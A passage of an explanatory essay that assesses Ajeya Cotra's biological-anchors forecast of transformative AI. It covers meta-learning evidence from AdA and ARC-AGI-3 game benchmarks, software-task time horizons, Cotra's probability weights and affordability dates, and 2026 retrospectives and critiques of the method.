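DeepMind came much closer in 2023 with AdA, an agent whose parameters do not change while it learns a new task (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*). AdA acts in a simulated three-dimensional world, and many of its tasks have hidden rules. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. AdA has to find out by experiment which objects to combine, and a wrong combination can make the goal unreachable.

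Each attempt at a task lasts 10 to 40 seconds. In training, AdA had one to six attempts at each task. As in Duan and colleagues' slot-machine experiment, its memory lasted until the task changed.

The main version of AdA had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps. That is about 100 years of play if a step is one frame, or about 400 years if it is four frames, the interval at which AdA receives observations. The tasks came from a pool of 25 billion, and a program kept selecting those that were neither too easy nor too hard for AdA at the time.

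The team then tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks, and on more than 80 per cent of them it did better when it had more attempts. On 30 hand-designed tasks, its median score rose about as steeply with each attempt as human players' did. (The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.) AdA also kept improving over 8 and 13 attempts, although it had never had more than 6 in training. It could not solve a task in which the player has to use one object to move another, a skill its training had almost never required.

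AdA learned from much less experience than Cotra's formula implies. The formula gives about 12 billion training examples for 353 million parameters. If each example is an episode of a minute and a half, 100 to 400 years of play contain about 40 million to 150 million examples, which is 80 to 300 times fewer than the formula gives.

There are several possible reasons. AdA earned rewards during each attempt, which often showed whether a change had helped before the episode ended. It saved some experience by imitating a smaller network at first, and more by practising on well-chosen tasks. All of its tasks also took place in one world with the same physics and controls, so it had less to learn than a model that faces unrelated games. The comparison still suggests that the formula, which Cotra fitted to other kinds of training, can be wrong by a factor of a hundred even for short episodes.

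### Learning unfamiliar games in 2026

The closest thing to Cotra's video-game test is now ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 turn-based puzzle games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. They must work out what the shapes are, what each action does and what counts as winning, then apply this to harder levels. The foundation keeps many of the games hidden so a model can't memorise them.

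A score of 100 per cent means finishing every level in no more actions than the median person who completed it. At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) put people at 100 per cent and the best AI at 0.26 per cent, but the figure for people means only that at least two testers beat each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes sessions in which 458 members of the public played games they had never seen. On the 25 public games, testers completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent.

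Models remained far below even that level for a few months. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored up to 99.9 per cent in September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results for December.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Score with ARC Prize's standard set-up | Score with the developer's own memory features |
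|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at the launch | March | Below 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, so it measures sample efficiency fairly directly. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games. Astra was much less efficient in its use of computation. The run in which it scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000 in total, while human testers were paid about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

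Astra's notes show that it invented a compact notation for the positions of objects, the lengths of moving parts and the order in which to change them. In a separate test where it could run code, it played a maze game with guards and patrols. It first wrote a program for finding its way, then added programs for fighting, for predicting the patrols and for comparing its predictions with what happened.

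This passes Cotra's test in most respects. The games were new to the model, people need some practice to play them, and the model played them well instead of only predicting how they would respond. But the games are shorter than the few hours Cotra had allowed. Testers got through about nine in a 90-minute session, or about ten minutes each.

Models have also beaten longer games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* and won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. These wins are weaker evidence of learning, because the internet has plenty of advice about *Pokémon* and the first *Slay the Spire*.

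### Where the learning happens

As with AdA, a model's parameters stay fixed while it plays, so everything it learns about a game has to be in its context, the text it can consult when it chooses a move. Memory therefore makes a large difference to the scores. In July, the standard set-up deleted a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the oldest material with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

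Better instructions for using the context helped even more. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, check its predictions against what happened and plan their moves with it. GPT-5.6 scored 95 per cent on the public games this way. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99 per cent, with the stronger Fable 5 replaying any game on which Opus had scored below 80. The researchers changed no parameters, so models that seemed unable to learn the games in the spring and early summer may have lacked a good method more than the ability.

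Learning of this sort no longer requires one of the largest models. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran an open model with 176 billion parameters for nine hours on a single graphics card, without internet access, and scored 75.6 per cent on a public leaderboard. The agents tested their guesses with short series of actions. They kept files of confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable scripts, which they consulted after the earlier text had left their context. Frieder did not train the model on the test games.

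That model could not have learned its skill as the long-horizon hypothesis describes, with every training example a complete attempt to learn something. For 176 billion parameters, Cotra's formula gives about 1.7 × 10^12 examples. If each were a ten-minute attempt to learn a game, the model would need 32 million subjective years of experience, equivalent to about 3,500 trillion words. Developers train language models on tens of trillions of words. Many models use only part of their network for each word, but even if only a tenth of the parameters counted, the model would need more than 500 trillion words.

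Cotra's own calculation, for a much smaller network that learns a game in an hour, came to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Comparing this with the computation developers actually use would be misleading, because their models can also write, program and do mathematics. Making such a model learn games quickly may take very little extra computation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model's abilities to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not state how much computation went into each.

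### Learning a language from as many words as a child hears

Gradient descent itself has improved much less by Cotra's other standard. In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual research contest, entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child has heard by the early teens. The best of these small models do well on basic tests of language, such as telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but nobody has used so little text to train a model that can reason or program like the leading ones. GPT-3's training text was more than 2,000 times as long as the contest allows.

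So the models that learn a game in fewer moves than people do acquired their general abilities from far more experience than any person has. This is roughly what Cotra described in 2020: slow training that produces a fast learner. If her estimate was wrong, the error was in how long the episodes in the slow training would need to be.

### Long tasks and long horizons

Software engineering provides evidence about much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It rates each model by its time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the time horizon doubled about every three and a half months in 2025.

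METR's time horizon, which describes a finished model, is easy to confuse with Cotra's effective horizon length, which describes its training. One can be long when the other is short or does not exist. A pocket calculator, for example, can do sums that would take a person all day, but it has no effective horizon length because nobody trained it.

Redwood Research estimates that by March 2026, models' time horizon was between a month and several years for software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. That is at least 20 times as long as on METR's set of tasks. Redwood had models work almost alone on two projects that would each take people between 3 and 30 years, and judged that they completed 3 to 12 months' worth of work. One project matched or nearly matched a commercial program in some respects and fell short in others. The code was poor, and the models had to be reminded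 of their priorities and told to keep going.

They managed this largely by turning a long task into many short ones. A model writes a set of tests, runs its program, fixes whatever fails and repeats. It does not have to work for months without making mistakes, because it can keep finding and correcting them. A model that can do this reliably has no obvious limit on the length of its tasks, even if it learned to write tests and fix errors from examples that took minutes.

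A model does much worse when it can't easily check its own work. On an AI research problem that people had already worked on extensively, the same set-up made a few days' to a little over a week's progress. It spent most of its time on small adjustments, chose poorly among ideas and wasted time waiting for experiments. Redwood Research describes this weakness as a lack of taste and judgment, which improve more slowly than other abilities and carry over poorly between fields.

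### Did short training generalise, or did developers pay for meta-learning?

There are two ways to explain how models came to learn quickly and finish long tasks. They may have acquired the necessary skills from predicting text and doing short exercises, and these skills also worked over longer periods. Alternatively, reinforcement learning on long tasks may itself be a form of meta-learning, since it rewards a model for finding things out early in a task and using them later. In that case, developers would have done the kind of training Cotra described, but used much less computation than she expected.

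The results from Zeng and colleagues favour the first explanation. Their method gave models a procedure familiar to scientists, and models with extensive training in science and coding could follow it in games unlike any they had encountered. AdA also offers some support, since training with up to six attempts prepared it for thirteen.

However, the effect of deleting GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning suggests that reinforcement learning matters too. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in the context, and when the context grows too long, a summary replaces the older part. This gives a model practice in recording what it finds and using it later, much as Duan and colleagues' network had to keep track of its slot machines. A model trained this way would naturally do badly without that record.

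Such training episodes may last for hours of subjective time. OpenAI ran its ARC-AGI-3 experiments with a context of 175,000 tokens, or about 130,000 words. At three or four words per subjective second, a task that fills this context once lasts about ten subjective hours, which is close to the median horizon of 8.8 hours under Cotra's medium-horizon hypothesis.

A rough calculation shows why developers could do this. Suppose a model uses 10^11 parameters for every token. Generating and training on an episode of 175,000 tokens takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, or about 10^17 FLOP per episode. Cotra's formula would require 10^12 such episodes, or 10^29 FLOP. A developer who spent 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning could run only about 100 million episodes, one ten-thousandth as many as the formula requires.

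If reinforcement learning teaches models to learn, it must do so with very few long episodes, because training on text has already set nearly all of the parameters to useful values. This resembles the second reading of the genome anchor, in which only one example in 30,000 has to be long. But the small number of long episodes is also compatible with short training having produced most of the models' ability to learn. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to train otherwise identical models with and without long episodes and compare how quickly they learn unfamiliar things.

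Whether efficient learning must be trained for affects estimates of computation less than one might expect, because developers have produced models that learn for minutes or hours at a time with far less computation than it would take to train a whole network on long episodes. Redwood Research notes that developers generally can't run reinforcement learning with as many resources as a model will use in deployment, but that what a model learns from smaller tasks may well transfer.

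The evidence is weaker for open-ended work. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it impressive that Astra builds explicit models of unfamiliar games, but thought the key question was how robust this ability is. He expected it to work best where a computer can check the answer. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. According to Faisal, the foundation's next benchmark, planned for early 2027, will test whether models can come up with new ideas.

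Nobody has yet tested the kind of learning that led Cotra to such long horizons, in which a person takes months to master a profession or a branch of mathematics. An ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person about ten minutes, while Cotra's default training episode lasts a subjective year, more than 50,000 times as long. A model can keep notes for months, but it has to make good use of them. In the software projects, Redwood Research found that a person could often spot a model's mistakes in a few minutes, but that the models were not very good at taking the person's advice.

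## Weighting the two anchors and turning them into dates

Cotra gave each of her six hypotheses a probability and combined them into a single forecast of the computation that training would take with 2020 algorithms. She then estimated when someone could afford that much computation. She gave the evolution anchor only 10 per cent, so it has little effect on the median date but a larger effect on the chance that transformative AI does not arrive until the next century.

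### How Cotra chose the probabilities

Cotra started by judging that the long-horizon estimate or something lower had about an 80 per cent chance of being enough, and that the evolution anchor or something lower had about a 90 per cent chance.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 25% |
| Genome anchor | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 65% |
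| Long horizon | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution anchor | 10% | 90% |
| More than any of these | 10% | 100% |

Some summaries give different weights. Epoch AI's guide, for example, lists 15 per cent for short horizons and 20 per cent for long ones, which leaves the total at 90 per cent.

To reach 80 per cent, Cotra asked what could make the long-horizon estimate too low. Gradient descent might get stuck and never find a good model, even if some setting of the parameters would produce one. Or a transformative model might have to be many orders of magnitude larger than a brain, or need far more than ten examples per parameter. She saw no strong reason to expect any of this. Gradient descent had already produced models that could write, and their slowness at learning new skills might only mean that they were too small. She estimated that the models of 2020 should have been much less capable than a mouse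 and only somewhat more capable than a bee.

She gave medium horizons the highest probability. If learning to learn would naively require episodes of several subjective months, she found it quite plausible that engineers could shorten them by two or three orders of magnitude, to hours or days. Reaching the short-horizon range would require shortening them by five or six orders of magnitude. But several researchers had told her that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the computation used in training, so she gave short horizons 20 per cent.

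The 10 per cent for the evolution anchor is the difference between Cotra's two broad judgments, 90 and 80 per cent, so it is sensitive to both. She could understand someone giving a one-third chance, instead of her 80 per cent, that the long-horizon estimate or less is enough. A forecaster who did that and kept her 90 per cent would have to give the evolution anchor 57 per cent.

Cotra assigned these probabilities to amounts of computation, counting a hypothesis as correct if training took roughly the amount it predicts, whatever method researchers used. If someone used 10^31 FLOP to train a model to learn quickly, the short-horizon hypothesis would count as correct. The 15 per cent for long horizons is therefore not the probability that training must include subjective years of learning to learn.

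### Removing amounts that companies could already afford

Before mixing the hypotheses, Cotra reduced the probability of amounts of computation that were already affordable. AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million to train. If a transformative model took no more than that, some company would probably have trained one already, or at least a model with enormous economic effects. She called this an "efficient markets" argument, after the idea that investors rarely overlook easy profits.

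She set the probability of anything below 10^23 FLOP to zero and left the probabilities above 10^27 unchanged. Between the two, the reduction shrank evenly with each order of magnitude, so 10^24 FLOP kept a quarter of its original probability, 10^25 kept half and 10^26 kept three-quarters. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a run of 10^27 FLOP would have cost $10 billion in 2020, so nobody having tried one was no evidence that it would fail.

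The cut removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's distribution, 10 per cent of the short-horizon distribution and less than 5 per cent of each of the others. The evolution anchor's median is 14 orders of magnitude above the point where the cut ends. Cotra treated the lifetime anchor's loss as a reason to doubt that hypothesis, which is partly why she gave it only 5 per cent of the weight. She describes the loss as almost a factor of two, but losing 30 per cent is a factor of about 1.4.

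### When each estimate becomes affordable

Cotra's dates depend on how quickly computation gets cheaper, how quickly developers increase their spending on it, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the amount they need. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by about six orders of magnitude. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts 1 per cent of US GDP at about $233 billion in 2021.

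Her spreadsheet starts in 2025, when a training run costs $1 billion and a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP. She caps the FLOP per dollar at 10^24 and assumes the economy grows by 3 per cent a year.

She set a separate rate of algorithmic improvement for each hypothesis. She also limited the total improvement, with a higher limit for hypotheses that required more computation. Without a limit, a requirement that halved every two years would fall by 12 orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2100.

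The dates in the last column of the table come from applying these trends to the medians, with each trend continuing at its full rate until it reaches its limit. If the trends slowed gradually instead, the dates would be later.

| Hypothesis | Median in 2020, in FLOP | Halves every | Lowest median by 2100, in FLOP | Affordable in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 10^26 | 2028 |
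| Short horizon | 10^31 | 3 years | 3 × 10^29 | 2035 |
| Genome anchor | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 3 × 10^30 | 2042 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 3 × 10^31 | 2043 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2 years | 10^34 | 2062 |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 2 years | 10^36 | 2077 |

For the long-horizon hypothesis, algorithms reach their limit in about 2047, when the requirement has fallen to 10^34 FLOP. For the evolution anchor, they reach it in about 2053, at 10^36 FLOP. After that, developers have to wait for cheaper computers and a larger economy:

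- Long horizon, 2062: 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP per dollar × $780 billion = about 9 × 10^33 FLOP
- Evolution anchor, 2077: 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP per dollar × $1.2 trillion = about 9 × 10^35 FLOP

Both totals pass the requirement a few months later.

The date for the evolution anchor depends heavily on how much algorithms can improve. On these trends, the largest affordable run in 2100 is about 2.4 × 10^36 FLOP. If algorithms could improve by four orders of magnitude instead of five, the requirement would fall only to 10^37 FLOP, which nobody could afford this century. With no improvement, the requirement would be about 40,000 times the largest affordable run in 2100. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model.

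Her full model uses whole distributions instead of medians. Epoch AI reports that the model gives transformative AI a probability of about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100, with a median of 2052. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also ran the model with conservative and aggressive inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the probability by 2036 as 2 per cent with the conservative inputs, 18 per cent with her best guesses and 45 per cent with the aggressive inputs. The median with the conservative inputs is 2090.

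### How much the evolution anchor changes the forecast

Ahuja and Schmidt point out that giving the evolution anchor more weight makes the forecast later. A rough calculation based on the trends above gives a 24 per cent chance that the anchor's compute requirement will be affordable by 2052 and a 53 per cent chance by 2100. This assumes that the uncertainty about the requirement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, the smallest Cotra considered.

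The evolution anchor has a weight of 10 per cent and supplies 2.4 of the 50 percentage points of probability that the model has accumulated by 2052. The other 47.6 points come from the remaining 90 per cent of the weight. If the evolution anchor were removed and the other weights were scaled up to total 100 per cent, those 47.6 points would become about 53. The model gains about 1.5 points a year around 2050, so its median would come roughly two years earlier.

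| Treatment of the evolution anchor | Median year | Chance of waiting beyond 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 2050 | 19% |
| Weight of 3% | 2051 | 20% |
| Weight of 10%, as in Cotra's forecast | 2052 | 22% |
| Weight of 10%, requirement a million times higher | 2053 | 26% |
| Weight of 57%, with one-third for everything cheaper | About 2070 | 40% |
| The only hypothesis | 2077 | 47% |

The first two rows divide the freed probability proportionally among all the other possibilities, including that none of the hypotheses is enough. The fourth row corresponds to the largest selection-effect correction that Ahuja and Schmidt report, six orders of magnitude. This correction moves the median by only about a year, because the anchor contributes very little by the 2050s even without it.

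So most of the disputes about worms, environments and luck hardly affect the median of Cotra's forecast. They matter to someone who doubts all the hypotheses that require less computation, or who mainly wants to know the chance that transformative AI will not arrive this century. Hobbhahn reduced the evolution anchor's weight to 3 per cent, because gradient descent searches more efficiently than evolution, and got a median of 2036. On this calculation, that reduction explains about one year of the difference from Cotra, and his other changes explain the rest.

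Assumptions about money have a much larger effect. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs with those of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost only $35 million, spending to double every 8.4 years, and the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but with their inputs the medium-horizon estimate still becomes affordable in about 2081 instead of 2043.

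### How the forecast has held up

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040 and raised the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15 to 35 per cent, mainly because she now thought automating most of AI research would be enough to bring about the rest of the transformation. She had also underestimated, by almost a factor of ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. At the rate she assumed, prices would take about eight years to fall that much.

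Commenters noticed that Cotra's new forecast put 15 percentage points of probability in the four years after 2036 but only 10 in the decade after 2040. She answered that developers could increase their spending quickly while it was still low, but could not keep doing so for decades. If the spending boom ended without transformative AI, the probability would rise more slowly afterward.

By February 2026, even 2040 looked late to many forecasters. That month, Scott Alexander guessed in a retrospective on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that Cotra's own median had moved earlier again. He relied on John Crox's 2025 assessment of a model that Tom Davidson had built on Cotra's. Davidson had added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

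Crox compared the models' assumptions with Epoch AI's data on effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Physical computation grew 3.6-fold a year, and the efficiency of algorithms grew threefold. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computation were close. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the median date moved to 2030.

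Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of programs that classify images. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match an early program called AlexNet fell by a factor of 44, or halved about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers could not measure progress towards it directly. A threefold improvement each year means halving about every seven and a half months, so her estimate would have been too slow even without this adjustment. Alexander explains the difference by arguing that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks, where researchers have not yet found the easy improvements, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task.

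Alexander argued that the choice of anchors mattered little by comparison. The next table shows why, using a simple forecast that starts with GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and assumes effective compute grows at a constant rate until it reaches each median.

| Median to reach, in 2020 FLOP | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, 10^31 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium horizon, 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
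| Long horizon, 10^38 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution anchor, 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

The short-horizon estimate and the evolution anchor are 18 years apart at the slower rate and less than ten years apart at the faster rate. The long-horizon estimate and the evolution anchor differ by three orders of magnitude, and an error of that size in the requirement shifts the date by only about three years.

The later dates in the right-hand column are too early if growth slows, as it probably must. By about 2031, a threefold annual improvement in algorithms would use up the five orders of magnitude of improvement that Cotra allowed for the evolution anchor. Spending on a single training run can't grow faster than the economy for long. If growth slows, the choice of anchor would again have more effect on the dates, because each extra order of magnitude would take longer to reach.

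Alexander also pointed out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon hypothesis, which he found the most plausible, barely changes the model's answer. In the simplified calculation above, though, that hypothesis alone gives 2043, nine years before the full model's median.

His reasons for preferring that hypothesis are less convincing. He argued that models could already complete tasks that take people hours, which ruled out horizons of seconds. But the length of the tasks a finished model can complete doesn't establish how long its training episodes had to be.

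### Objections to the retrospective

David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whose point Alexander repeated in *Open Thread 422*, questioned which year Cotra's estimates apply to. She had estimated that 2020 algorithms were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

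This matters because the model lowers the compute requirement to account for algorithmic progress only from 2020 onwards. If the estimate described the algorithms of 2010, it left out ten years of progress. The 2020 requirement would then be 32 times too high at the rate Cotra assumed for longer horizons, or about 59,000 times too high if algorithms improved threefold each year. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.

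The evolution anchor has a similar weakness, although it does not use that adjustment. It assumes that engineers search about as efficiently as natural selection did, but nothing in the calculation makes that assumption specific to 2020, so a forecaster in 1990 could have used the same worm counts and reached the same 10^41 FLOP.

Another critic rejected Alexander's defence that the extreme anchors cancel out. The critic compared it to an economist whose growth forecast is sensible on average only because it gives some probability to the end of the world and some to a gift of technology from aliens. Nobody should trust the middle of such a forecast just because the absurd parts balance. The critic also thought that a total consisting mostly of nematodes should have been a warning about the method. Rough estimates work well when each input is wrong by a factor of two or so, but not when an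 input may be unrelated to the answer.

The comparison is unfair if the evolution anchor is treated as an upper bound, but it applies to Cotra's use of 10^41 FLOP as the central estimate of a hypothesis.

The same critic argued that AI progress had sped up partly because, from about 2024, developers improved their models by letting them do more computation while answering. Cotra's model leaves this out because it forecasts training computation. Alexander had acknowledged the change but thought it too small to explain the error. A commenter agreed with him, arguing that the method gave developers about two years of progress at almost no cost but soon became expensive.

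Yudkowsky objected that the model is too flexible to be informative. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who sees his work as building on Cotra's, recalled changing the inputs in her spreadsheet to values he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should trust a method that can give 2030 as easily as 2050, and suspected that people choose the inputs to suit their intuitions. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

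Both could be right. The framework shows which quantities matter, and it became fairly accurate once forecasters had measured how fast effective compute was growing. But those measurements did not come from biology. In 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues set the requirement in their own model by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers, how much AI companies earn and how long a task AI can complete.

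### Comparing the anchors with current training runs

Developers now train models far more capable than GPT-3 with a tiny fraction of the computation in either anchor. Anthropic stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

Cotra estimates that all the nervous systems on Earth perform a total of 10^25 FLOP every second, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP equals ten seconds of evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt made the same comparison in 2023 with GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. They found it hard to take the evolutionary totals seriously when developers had achieved so much with so little computation. They also thought Cotra's anchors had become less useful because forecasters could now extrapolate from AI progress.

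Cotra's medians assume the algorithms of 2020, so comparing them with computation used in 2026 requires adjusting for six years of algorithmic progress. If efficiency tripled each year, 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020. That is seven times the median for the lifetime anchor and 1/140 of the median for short horizons. It is less than a billionth of the long-horizon median and less than a trillionth of the evolutionary one.

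None of these models has yet made the world economy double every two and a half years, which was Cotra's standard for transformative AI. By the logic of her efficient-market cut, this is some evidence that transformative AI needs more computation than developers have used so far, which slightly raises the probability of all the higher estimates. Removing the whole lifetime anchor and a quarter of the short-horizon hypothesis would raise the weight of the evolution anchor from 10 to about 11 per cent. The cut is also less persuasive now than in 2020, because a model released in the past few months has had little time to change the economy.

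The models' abilities are stronger evidence in the other direction. The models learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people and complete months' worth of some kinds of software work. Cotra had expected abilities like these to be among the hardest to train. Each one developers obtain with 10^26 FLOP makes it less likely that the rest will take 10^12 times as much effective computation.

If a transformative model does arrive with so little computation, the evolution anchor will have been too high as an estimate of what training needs, but it will still hold as a ceiling, because a ceiling of 10^41 FLOP allows for any smaller amount. Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends Cotra's method on similar grounds, while accepting most of the criticisms he had heard of it. Engineers who succeed sooner by training on human writing will not have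 tested whether repeating evolution's search would have worked. To refute the ceiling, someone would have to run a well-designed search with the equivalent of 10^41 FLOP and fail, and on Cotra's own trends nobody could afford such a search before the late 2070s.
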